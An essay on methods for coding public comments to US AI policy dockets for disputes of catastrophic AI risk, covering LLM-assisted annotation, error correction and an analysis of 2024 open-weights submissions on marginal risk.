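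Chilson and Whitehair come closest to disputing the risk directly when they remark that developing AI models is "quite a bit physically safer" than generating electricity. They don't mention loss of control there, so the remark should go into the coder's notes as an implied view. Their central proposal counts as "other objection" because they think the rules target the wrong thing. Their argument that the First Amendment limits what the government can do about open models counts as jurisdiction. They also make a marginal-risk argument, writing that decades of experience with open-source software contradict the idea that open models are inherently riskier than closed ones. They say policymakers are "rightly concerned" about misuse but don't describe anything catastrophic, so the acceptance code doesn't apply.

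### When a filer writes about today's models

Saying that current models cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is different from saying that no model ever will. Good evidence for the first claim directly answers a supporter of regulation who says today's models already provide such help, but it doesn't answer someone who is worried about the models of three years from now.

Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a submission by researchers writing in a personal capacity, described the evidence as limited "at present" and noted that new studies were appearing almost weekly. A coder who omitted these qualifications would record a finding about early 2024 as a forecast.

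The rule is to mark claims that present models are safe as "present models only", keep them out of the main count of direct disputes, and report them separately with their dates. A filer who gives a reason why later models will also be safe is making a broader claim. In Koçak and colleagues' catalogue, ten speakers argued that AI progress is narrow and gradual, that human-level AI may need new breakthroughs, and that catastrophe is therefore not imminent. Their argument is about the future, so it belongs under "distant".

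### Whether a marginal-risk argument is a partial dispute

NTIA defined the marginal risk of open weights as the additional risk they pose compared with closed models or other technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% without open models and 2.1% with them. A filer can correctly say that open models add only a tenth of a percentage point, but the 2% yearly risk without them would still be alarmingly high.

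A marginal-risk argument disputes the danger of one act, not the danger as a whole. The researchers in the Stanford HAI submission found no persuasive evidence of added risk in most of the areas they reviewed, but they called concern about misuse "warranted", so coding them as denying the risk would contradict what they wrote.

Sometimes a filer disputes both the risk that AI adds and the danger that exists without it. One speaker in the podcast catalogue said that language models add nothing meaningful to what people can already learn about biological weapons, and that even capable groups avoid such weapons, partly for fear of harming themselves. The first claim is about marginal risk, while the second is a reason to think biological attacks are unlikely with or without AI. A submission that made both claims would get both codes.

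The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports that the AI Alliance wanted independent research on how to assess the marginal risks of open models, to shape regulation. This gets no marginal-risk code because a request for research isn't a claim that the risks are large or small.

Someone could still reasonably count marginal-risk arguments as partial disputes, because both are reasons to worry less. The choice has a large effect on the result, even though the organisations' comments are the same. Suppose 100 organisations oppose limits on open models. Ten of them dispute catastrophic risk directly, 35 make a marginal-risk argument, and 5 of those do both. If only direct disputes count, 10% of the organisations dispute the danger. If marginal-risk arguments count too, the figure is 40%, because 30 organisations make only that argument. Counting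 each of those 30 as half a dispute gives 25%.

Five real comments from the 2024 docket, from Stout, the Stanford HAI researchers, Chilson and Whitehair, the Center for Data Innovation and the Reason Foundation, show the same thing on a small scale. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, saw no evidence of specific risks "over and above those of more closed approaches", according to its *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators*. Under the narrow rule, only Stout disputes the danger. Counting marginal-risk arguments too adds the Stanford HAI researchers, the Reason Foundation, and Chilson and Whitehair, making four out of five. If a stricter coder decided that Stout's "hypothetical" was too general to count, the narrow total would fall to zero. Five hand-picked comments are not enough to estimate the rate in the whole docket, but a full count would involve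 the same decisions hundreds of times.

Climate research has had a similar argument. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) explains that in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, distinguished "old denial", which claims that warming isn't happening or that humans aren't causing it, from "new denial", which attacks climate solutions and their supporters. In the congressional data, Republicans made 6,351 speeches claiming that solutions won't work, while outright denial of the science was relatively rare. Counting new denial therefore makes denial in Congress very common rather than rare.

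For AI, the narrow rule is better for the headline figure, because the question is whether opponents said the danger was not real. Researchers should also publish the codes for every submission, so that anyone who prefers the broad rule can recalculate the figure.

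## Coding thousands of submissions and measuring the error

At five minutes each, the 10,068 Action Plan responses would take one person about 21 working weeks to read. Researchers who code whole dockets therefore often use large language models or crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay. The coder, whether a model or a person, gets a codebook and one submission at a time and decides which codes apply. Because every coder makes mistakes, researchers carefully label a small group of documents themselves, called a gold set, and check how often the coder's labels match their own.

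### Imbue's study of the 2023 docket

Imbue gave an unusually detailed account of how it studied the accountability docket, including the parts that failed. Its staff wrote 15 questions to ask about each of the 1,198 individual comments left after its exclusions. Two were about whether the commenter was an artist or a programmer. Most of the others were about worries, such as job loss, copyright, privacy, deepfakes or AI systems that "will behave out of control". The possible answers were yes, no and unsure.

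For every comment, Imbue asked GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023) each question at least three times and kept the most common answer. Language models' output is partly random, so repeating a question reduces the effect of odd answers. Imbue also tried Claude 2, an Anthropic model from the same year, but GPT-4 did better.

For the gold set, the staff chose 18 comments of various lengths, with at least one likely yes and one likely no for every question. They recruited 406 crowd workers through Prolific. Each batch of six comments included one from the gold set and went to three people. Imbue threw out the answers of anyone who differed too much from the gold labels or from the other readers. The crowd labelled 929 comments, none longer than 2,000 characters, for about $4,000, and the language models cost about the same.

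GPT-4 matched the gold labels slightly more often than the crowd did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both more often reported a worry the author hadn't expressed than missed one the author had.

Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that copyright and personal economic harm, such as job loss, were the most common worries, and that uncontrolled AI came up much less often. About 9% of commenters described a harm that AI had done to them personally, and two-thirds described harm to a group. Three-quarters called for regulation, while 16% thought regulating AI would be difficult. Artists made up 21% of the commenters but only 1.6% of the American workforce, which helps explain why copyright ranked so high. The request for comments also came from the Commerce Department, so income and intellectual property were natural subjects.

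The low figure for uncontrolled AI shows that individuals seldom expressed concern about it, but it doesn't show how many disputed the danger. The question was whether the author expressed concern, so someone who called the danger a fantasy and someone who wrote only about stolen drawings would both count as "no".

Imbue first asked language models to summarise the comments, but found that the summaries often hid important content. This matters a great deal for counting disputes, because a summary could easily leave out a passing remark that extinction is a fantasy. Asking a specific question about the full text of each comment worked better.

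The questions about loss of control and human values were the least reliable of the 15, while those about the author's work were the most reliable. This may be partly because the question on values also asked about AI that manipulates people, so a coder had to judge two worries at once. The subject is also vaguer than copyright. A commenter who writes that AI is "out of control" may mean the machines or the companies that build them. A count of arguments about catastrophic risk depends on such judgements.

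Some of the other lessons may be out of date. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering led it to cite evidence that wasn't in the comment, which produced more false positives. Today's models reason much better, but checking that a quoted passage appears in the comment is still easy and worthwhile.

### What a perfect score on 18 comments proves

By the end of the adjustments, GPT-4 answered almost all the gold questions correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each question was tested on only 18 comments. A coder with a true accuracy of 81.5% on a question would get it right on all 18 about one time in 40 (0.815^18 ≈ 0.025). By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with an accuracy as low as about 81%.

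The uncertainty is greater for rare answers. If only 3 of the 18 comments expressed a particular worry, a coder who spotted all three could still be missing about 70% of such comments in the docket. A coder would need a perfect score on 72 comments to rule out an accuracy below 95%, and on about 370 to rule out an accuracy below 99%.

These calculations also assume that the gold comments are a random sample that played no part in designing the system. Imbue chose its 18 by hand. Its staff rewrote or dropped questions until the crowd answered them consistently on those comments, and edited the prompt after studying GPT-4's mistakes on them, so the score is probably too high. A better approach is to draw two random sets of comments, one for adjusting the questions and prompts and one that nobody uses until the adjustments are finished.

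### Measuring agreement between coders

A gold set depends on its labelers' judgment, so at least two people should label it independently and compare results. The percentage of comments on which they agree is a misleading measure when a code is rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 comments and each flags 40 as direct disputes, but only 20 of the flagged comments are the same. They agree on 960 comments, the 20 that both flagged and the 940 that neither did. That is 96% agreement, even though each coder flagged only half of the comments that the other flagged.

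Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as the most commonly used measure for two raters, allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each flagged as many comments as they actually did, but at random. In the example it is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.923, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each coder had flagged half of the comments and the two had still agreed on 96%, kappa would have been 0.92.

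Kappa usually falls as categories get finer. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), two experts judged how pairs of policy texts were related. Their kappa was 0.73 on whether the texts were related at all, but 0.53 when they chose among five categories.

Some statisticians think kappa tends to understate agreement on rare categories. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* attributes this partly to kappa's treatment of coders as if they were guessing. The simplest remedy is to publish the counts along with kappa, so readers can see that two coders shared 20 of their 40 flags.

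Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two coders can make the same mistake. This is a particular worry with language models, which learn from much of the same text. Harvard researchers reported 85% agreement between models on comments about AI, which is evidence of consistency, but people still have to check whether the shared labels are right.

### How well newer models code policy text

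GPT-4 is now more than three years old. A more recent test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers did the coding themselves, following the same written instructions as 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All but the oldest model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers did worse. The researchers had deliberately skipped training and practice rounds, so a well-trained team might have set a higher standard for the models to meet.

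People and models also tended to struggle with the same texts, which suggests that many disagreements came from unclear texts or instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, and most of the recent models improved too. For a study of catastrophic risk, clearer rules on what counts as a dispute may therefore help more than a better model.

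Models do much worse when they must choose among many similar categories, so testing them only on whether a comment supports or opposes a rule would overstate their accuracy on harder coding tasks. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, code 1,260 comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models correctly identified whether the writer supported the rule in 91–96% of the comments the researchers checked. When they had to assign each comment one of 17 main arguments, accuracy was between 41% and 70%, and all four models chose the same argument for only 30% of comments.

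Some of those errors are arguably matters of opinion, because a comment with three arguments may have no obvious main one. People should therefore choose each submission's main code themselves.

Newer models have the same weakness. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested models on election manifesto sentences that trained people had sorted into 56 categories. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right category 44% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 48%, though both used little reasoning and saw each sentence without its context. People also find this scheme hard. In earlier tests on British and New Zealand texts, trained coders matched the official answers only 47% and 60% of the time.

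Two findings from the manifesto study are reasons for caution in naming filers who disputed the danger. When Li and Fang reversed the order of the categories within each policy area, the overall accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, barely changed, but 24% of its individual labels did. A total can therefore stay stable even when the documents counted in it change. In three of the four model families, the stronger model was more likely to mislabel opposition to economic growth as support for environmental protection. A model might similarly mislabel marginal-risk arguments as denials of catastrophe, and upgrading to a stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix this.

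Scores can be much higher on easy material. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that the best cheap models reached 97–99% agreement with the reference labels on invented social media posts. But he kept only posts on which three leading models had all agreed, which removed most of the borderline cases.

None of these studies tested arguments about catastrophic risk. "Direct dispute" is a yes-or-no code, which suits language models, but a coder has to distinguish it from demands for evidence and other arguments that sound similar. Models will probably code it less accurately than whether a filer supports a rule, but more accurately than the 56 manifesto categories. Gielens and colleagues, whose 2025 study Haman summarises, found that GPT-4 Turbo was accurate overall on debates about social policy, but that its errors varied strongly between types of argument.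 Researchers therefore need a separate error rate for each code.

### Working out the true share

Three measures describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no code:

- Sensitivity is the share of real disputes that the coder flags.
- Specificity is the share of all other comments that the coder correctly leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose a language model flags 8% of a docket as direct disputes, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 measured against a gold set. The true share of disputes is then only 4%. The table shows why, using a docket of 1,000 comments.

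| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dispute | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No direct dispute | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The model correctly flags 32 of the 40 disputes, but it also wrongly flags 48 (5%) of the other 960 comments. Only 32 of its 80 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 40%.

In a real docket, researchers know the 8% and want the 4%. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones:

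observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the judgements of language models.

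The correction depends heavily on specificity when the thing being counted is rare. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the true share would be 6.5%. If it were 0.93, the share would be 1.4%, and below 0.92 the formula would give a negative number, which would mean the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Researchers only have an estimate of specificity, so a small gold set can make the corrected share almost useless.

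*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity figure came from only 32 people without the virus, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. A checked sample with no missed cases doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) still treats sensitivity as uncertain in that case.

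The error rates also have to come from the same kind of document they are applied to. A model that rarely errs on one-paragraph comments from artists may miss a sentence on page eleven of a trade association's letter. Submissions from organisations and individuals therefore need separate gold sets and corrections.

Imbue reported a bias towards false positives but did not describe correcting for it. If the bias affected the question on uncontrolled AI, even fewer commenters raised that worry than Imbue reported.

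When an argument is very rare, a large share of even an excellent model's flags are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up one item in a thousand. If a model wrongly flags just one in a thousand of the other items, about half of its flags are false. The same problem arose in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. That study applied the correction only within the reports that a search had picked out, where real cases were far more common.

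### A procedure for a rare argument

Direct disputes may well be this rare, so a good procedure should use language models to find candidates and people to judge them. It may be best to skip the models for submissions from organisations, because the 2023, 2024 and 2025 dockets contain only about 1,000 of these in total, which a small team could read in full. Models are more useful for submissions from individuals, who filed 9,313 of the Action Plan responses alone.

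Researchers should fix the codebook, the prompts and the exact model versions before they start coding submissions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models. They found that a researcher could produce a false "significant" result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Better models reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. An estimate from a single prompt, such as Dean Ball's for the 2024 open-weights docket, cannot show how much the result depends on the prompt's wording.

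The search should be as wide as possible. Researchers can search for words such as "extinction", "doomsday", "science fiction" and "speculative", and also use several models to check whether a comment contains anything about AI causing mass death or escaping human control. A comment goes on the list if it matches any search term or any model flags it. This produces many false positives, but they only add reading time, whereas a dispute missed at this stage is left out of the analysis. The models should quote the passage they rely on, so that a simple program can check that it appears in the comment.

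Two people then read every flagged comment independently, without seeing the models' labels, because a reader who sees a plausible label may just accept it. In *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a large study of federal comments, a checker who could see the language models' labels approved 97 of 102. A blind check of 52 items in the same study, on a different task, found 87% agreement.

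Tran and colleagues reduced hand coding by using Claude Opus 5 to sort 2,714 citations that simpler rules couldn't classify. They kept only its confident labels, which covered half the citations, and coded the rest by hand. Of the 623 confident labels they checked, 620 were right. But recognising a news article or a court case is much easier than recognising a dispute about extinction, so a count of disputes shouldn't rely on a model's confidence in this way.

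Some comments will remain borderline after both people have read them. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, counting every borderline text first as a no and then as a yes. If 20 of the 721 organisations in the Action Plan docket clearly disputed the danger and 10 more were borderline, the range would be 2.8% to 4.2%.

Finally, the researchers read a random sample of the comments that the search did not flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search flags 500 of the 9,313 individual responses and that 40 of those are direct disputes. If the researchers read 300 of the remaining 8,813 and find no disputes, up to 1.2% of that group, or about 108 comments, could still be disputes, so the total could be anywhere from 40 to 148. If they read 1,500 and found none, the maximum number missed would fall to about 22. Most of these responses are very short, so one person could probably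 read that many in a week. If the 1,500 contained three disputes, the best estimate would be that the search had missed about 18.

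## What was argued in the 2024 open-weights docket

Nobody has applied a procedure like this to the 2024 docket on open model weights. The only overall estimate comes from *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Its author, Dean Ball, writes about technology policy and had filed a comment himself.

Ball gave all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt. He also gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in novel-length pieces. Both models estimated that roughly 80% of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball's own impression was closer to 70%, and he didn't have time to check the models' estimates by hand. He suggested that ambiguous comments might account for the difference of about 33 comments.

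The two models' agreement is weak support for the estimate, because Ball did not check either model against comments labelled by a person. Individuals filed about three-quarters of the comments, so the estimate mostly reflects their views rather than those of organisations. Ball found that almost all the organisations that wanted to ban or severely restrict open models were non-profits focused on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions, though some people suspected them of wanting regulation to keep out competitors. Supporters of openness ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to the American Civil Liberties Union.

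### Why supporting open models is different from denying the danger

According to Ball, almost everyone acknowledged that open models carry risks, and most filers thought the benefits were worth the risks. The 80% is therefore not the share of filers who dismissed catastrophic risk.

A filer can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still favour open models. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written on behalf of that advocacy group, that open models make AI safer because outsiders can inspect them for flaws. A filer may also expect foreign developers to release similar models whatever the United States does, or may fear a few companies controlling the technology more than criminals misusing it.

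Ball also counted as supporters of openness many people who wanted the most capable models to stay closed at first and become open after a delay. Many others asked for "appropriate safeguards" on open models. Ball thought they wanted two incompatible things, because nobody can enforce safeguards once the weights are public. If he is right, they avoided a hard trade-off, but they didn't deny the danger.

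Conversely, someone who considers extinction fanciful might want restrictions because people use open models to make child sexual abuse material. The share of filers who disbelieved in catastrophe could therefore be higher than the 80%.

### Twelve submissions from both sides

The table below applies the codebook to twelve submissions from think tanks, academics, advocacy groups, companies and a trade association. SIIA, the trade association, filed its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) on behalf of roughly 375 software and information companies. Trivedi and Meysenburg wrote *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (2024) for a think-tank programme that promotes equal access to digital technology. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

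Six of the table's rows are based on excerpts. For Meta, Databricks, GitHub and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the excerpts come from quotations in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report on the consultation. Each of the six rows gives the main argument of the excerpt, but the filer may have made others.

This is a chosen set, not a random sample, and it supports no percentage of any kind.

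| Filer | Main argument | Direct dispute in the coded pages | Coded pages | Key pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation (think tank) | Cost: restrictions would slow innovation and reduce competition | Unsupported, grade 2, borderline | 1–6 | 4–6 |
| International Center for Law & Economics, by Stout (think tank) | Cost: broad rules would stifle development | Unsupported, grade 2, borderline; also accepts weapons risks | 1–17 | 4, 12–13 |
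| SIIA (trade association) | Other objection: size and openness are poor guides to danger | None | 1–9 | 3–5 |
| Public Knowledge, by Garcia and colleagues (advocacy group) | Cost: closed systems entrench big firms | None | 1–15 | 8–13 |
| Open Technology Institute, by Trivedi and Meysenburg (think tank) | Marginal risk | None | 1–16 | 9–13 |
| Abundance Institute, by Chilson and Whitehair (non-profit) | Other objection: regulate uses, not models | None | 1–21 | 3, 16–18 |
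| Stanford HAI (academics) | Marginal risk | None | Excerpts | 1 |
| Meta (AI developer) | Marginal risk | None | Excerpts | 16 |
| Databricks (AI developer) | Marginal risk: benefits outweigh it, even for the most advanced models | None | Excerpts | 2 |
| GitHub (software platform) | Marginal risk | None | Excerpts | 3 |
| Center for AI Policy (advocacy group) | Supports limits on high-risk models | None | Excerpts | 6 |
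| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (academics) | Warns that users can add dangerous abilities to open models | None | Excerpts | 5 |

### The two direct disputes

The Center for Data Innovation stated its direct dispute on the last page of its comment, writing that there is no evidence that models above certain computing thresholds "present novel risks that require extraordinary treatment". It added that "emergent" abilities, which appear abruptly as models grow, now seemed less likely than people had thought. The summary in the cover letter mentions neither point, so a coder who read only the summary would miss the dispute. Counting it raises the total under the narrow rule from one to two of the five comments used to compare the narrow and broad rules.

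To support its claim about emergence, the Center cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. The paper argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score their tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 75% to 90%, the share of sums it gets right goes from 8% to 24% to 59% (0.6^5, 0.75^5 and 0.9^5). A chart of correct sums shows a leap, even though accuracy on each digit rose at an even pace.

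This matters to the case for catastrophe because a dangerous ability that appears without warning is harder to prepare for. But the paper is about whether researchers can predict when an ability will appear, not how far abilities will eventually go, and a model that gradually becomes able to help design a virus is still dangerous. The Center didn't connect the paper to any particular catastrophe or explain which step of the opposing case it refutes, so grade 2 seems right, although a generous coder might choose grade 3.

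The Center's first sentence may also mean only that computing power is a poor way to pick out dangerous models, without disputing the danger itself. Trivedi and Meysenburg made that narrower criticism, pointing out that later models may need less computing power for the same abilities and that malicious developers could stay just below any threshold.

Stout called AI risks "largely hypothetical" on page 4, but on page 12 he described help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a clear risk and an obvious subject for regulation. His submission therefore needs two codes, acceptance and direct dispute. He also objected to the wording on loss of control in Biden's executive order, which covered models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. He thought officials could apply those words to almost any general-purpose AI system, but he never said whether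 an AI could escape human control.

Two other submissions come close to a direct dispute. SIIA wrote that some risks, such as those in cybersecurity, are "more speculative than proven", but it was summarising a research paper, and its footnote quotes the paper's finding that the *marginal* risk of open models is low. Trivedi and Meysenburg warned that talk of safety can become a "bogeyman" that leads regulators to overstate the risks of openness. They also thought people might be exaggerating the threat of hostile states using American open models, since those states can train their own and would distrust American code. Their argument is reasoned, but it concerns rivalry between states, and they didn't mention mass death or loss of control.

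Filers also had little time to write more thorough comments. At the end of the US Chamber of Commerce's comment, Richards (2024) repeated its complaint that the comment period was too short.

### Arguments that work even if the danger is real

Most of the opponents' other arguments didn't require a position on catastrophe. The Center for Data Innovation argued that if the United States restricted open models, China and other countries would fill the gap, American developers might move abroad, and the US government would have less influence over the models people used. Someone who fears a catastrophe could accept this whole argument, and might even find it more persuasive than other people do, since they have more reason to care who oversees the most powerful models.

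The Center also compared open models to encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free encryption program stronger than the government allowed anyone to export. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. The Center said policymakers learned that export limits hurt law-abiding users and American firms without keeping encryption from criminals.

Chilson and Whitehair used the same history to argue that model weights deserve First Amendment protection. A federal court held in the 1990s that the amendment protects encryption source code. They quoted a passage in which the court counted even technical information about building a hydrogen bomb as speech. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, although a court would still weigh the danger when deciding whether a particular restriction was justified.

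The encryption analogy is weak because it leaves out the size of the possible harm. If officials had been wrong about PGP, they could have tightened policing or changed the law afterwards. The Center's other example, the bank robber John Dillinger, has the same weakness. The Center noted that the government responded to getaway cars by strengthening law enforcement and creating the FBI, not by banning cars. That worked because the country could survive a few years of bank robberies while it adapted. The two sides disagree about whether the country could survive the worst misuse of AI for long enough to adapt.

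According to the Open Source Initiative, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially claims from AI companies that want protection from competition.

### The marginal-risk argument, step by step

The most common argument in the table is about marginal risk. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Baseline: establish what people can already do with search engines, other software and closed AI models.
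2. Added danger: work out how much more harm they could do if a developer also released a model's weights.
3. Evidence: require proof that the added danger is substantial, and not merely imaginable.
4. Conclusion: leave open models unrestricted until someone provides that proof.

The Stanford HAI researchers supplied the definition in the first two steps, and filers with very different aims adopted it. Filers differed more on the steps about evidence. GitHub wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". BSA, a software industry group, wanted policymakers to consider rules for open models only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. The Center for Data Innovation wanted oversight to focus on cases where open models perform dangerous tasks significantly better than closed ones.

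Garcia and colleagues illustrated the method with disinformation. Someone could modify an open model to produce false images, but could also use Photoshop or a closed AI model. A fair assessment therefore has to consider how much easier the open model makes producing them. If propagandists already have all the images they need, restricting open models would burden honest users and achieve little.

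The test doesn't always favour openness. Trivedi and Meysenburg accepted that open image models were measurably increasing the spread of child sexual abuse material, and SIIA accepted that open models added considerable risk in the case of fake intimate images. People had already documented both harms.

Claims about catastrophic risk are harder to support with evidence, because there are no victims to count when a catastrophe hasn't happened. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Testers can ask one group to plan a biological attack with only the internet and another to plan one with a model's help, then compare the plans. But such a test covers only the models that exist at the time.

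### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success using only a search engine, 2% using a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail, and 3% using an open model that has no working safeguards. Releasing the open model adds two percentage points compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the closed model. If another company has already released an equally capable open model, the new release doesn't increase the attacker's chance of success.

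Each of the three baselines gives a correct answer, so a filer can make the marginal risk of open models look larger or smaller by choosing among them. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed models, than for other technologies and smaller AI models, and than for open models already in circulation. NTIA said the last comparison matters most for policies that restrict release, since nobody can withdraw the models already released.

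Repeating that comparison for every new model can hide the cumulative risk. If each release adds only 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's 1% chance of success, no single release looks worth blocking, but ten releases raise the chance to 3%. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

The word "marginal" also caused some confusion, because it can mean either "additional" or "small". Garcia and colleagues used the first meaning when they asked what difference an open model makes. On the same page they wrote that open models "generally present only marginal risks", which sounds like the second. They offered no measurement showing that the additional risk is small. Coders should watch for this shift in meaning, since an additional risk can be very large.

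### The reply from those who wanted limits

Those who wanted limits replied in part that tests of current models are weak evidence about stronger ones. In March 2024 the available evidence came from models that developers had already released. It could show that those models gave attackers little help, but a rule on releases would mainly affect models that didn't exist yet. The Center for AI Policy therefore asked for better ways to predict when highly capable AI might arrive, as well as limits on high-risk weights.

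NTIA accepted this half of the reply. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model. A government that waits for such evidence could therefore act too late, even if everyone reports their results honestly.

Second, a release cannot be undone. A company can switch off a closed model or block a user, but once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep copying them. Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, also told NTIA that releases are irreversible, but it supported measures proportionate to risk rather than a ban.

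Safeguards don't fully solve the problem, because users can remove them. NTIA cited a study in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing the model's performance. Users can also add abilities that a developer left out on purpose. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

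Waiting is more attractive when a release cannot be undone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of enabling a disaster and that a year of testing would reveal whether it does. Releasing it now brings an extra year of benefits, worth 1 unit. Waiting is better if the disaster would do more than 10 units of harm, because a 10% chance of losing 10 units cancels out the benefit. Supporters of limits think the worst disasters would do vastly more harm than a year's delay.

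But the calculation depends on waiting to produce the missing knowledge. NTIA argued that banning releases would make evidence harder to gather, because outside researchers learn from models they can examine. The calculation also depends on other countries waiting too. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that American officials can do little about models that developers release abroad. If a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model three months later, the American delay has postponed the danger by only three months.

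### How quickly open models catch up

Both sides needed to know how long open models take to match closed ones. If the gap is short, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to anyone. NTIA asked filers to estimate the gap, and its endnotes quote several answers.

The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the gap was shrinking. By its account, an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but open models took only eight to ten months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible, and Hugging Face (2024), which runs a platform for sharing models, also answered that timelines vary.

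Companies with open models had a commercial reason to describe the gap between open and closed models as small, since that makes their own models look competitive. But a small gap also supports the case for limits, because it leaves the government less time to prepare, so Stability AI was in effect supplying evidence that its opponents could use. This is another reason to code filers' conclusions separately from the facts they offered.

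### What NTIA concluded in July 2024

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to prepare in case restrictions became necessary.

NTIA proposed that the government prepare by collecting evidence through research, audits and tests, comparing the results with thresholds set in advance, and acting if models crossed them, possibly by limiting access to the models. It also proposed testing the best closed models for early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. It called the time in between the "policymaking runway". NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

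In an appendix, NTIA illustrated how a threshold might work for weapons, without proposing it as a rule. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can buy the materials. In NTIA's example, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials that any specialist supplier may legally sell. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, the government would not need to act.

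NTIA based its findings "in large part" on the comments and on its own meetings with experts. The comments' influence is easiest to see in its choice of method. NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed on studying marginal risk, and quoted 17 filers in support, including Meta, Microsoft, Public Knowledge and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but it gave no count of the commenters who agreed. The idea had support from several kinds of organisation, but the 17 filers make up only about 5% of the docket.

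Some commenters accepted the same marginal-risk framework but reached different conclusions. Databricks used it to argue for releasing even the most advanced models, while the Johns Hopkins centre warned that users could give a biological model dangerous new abilities. A researcher who coded every mention of marginal risk as opposition to limits would put both on the same side.

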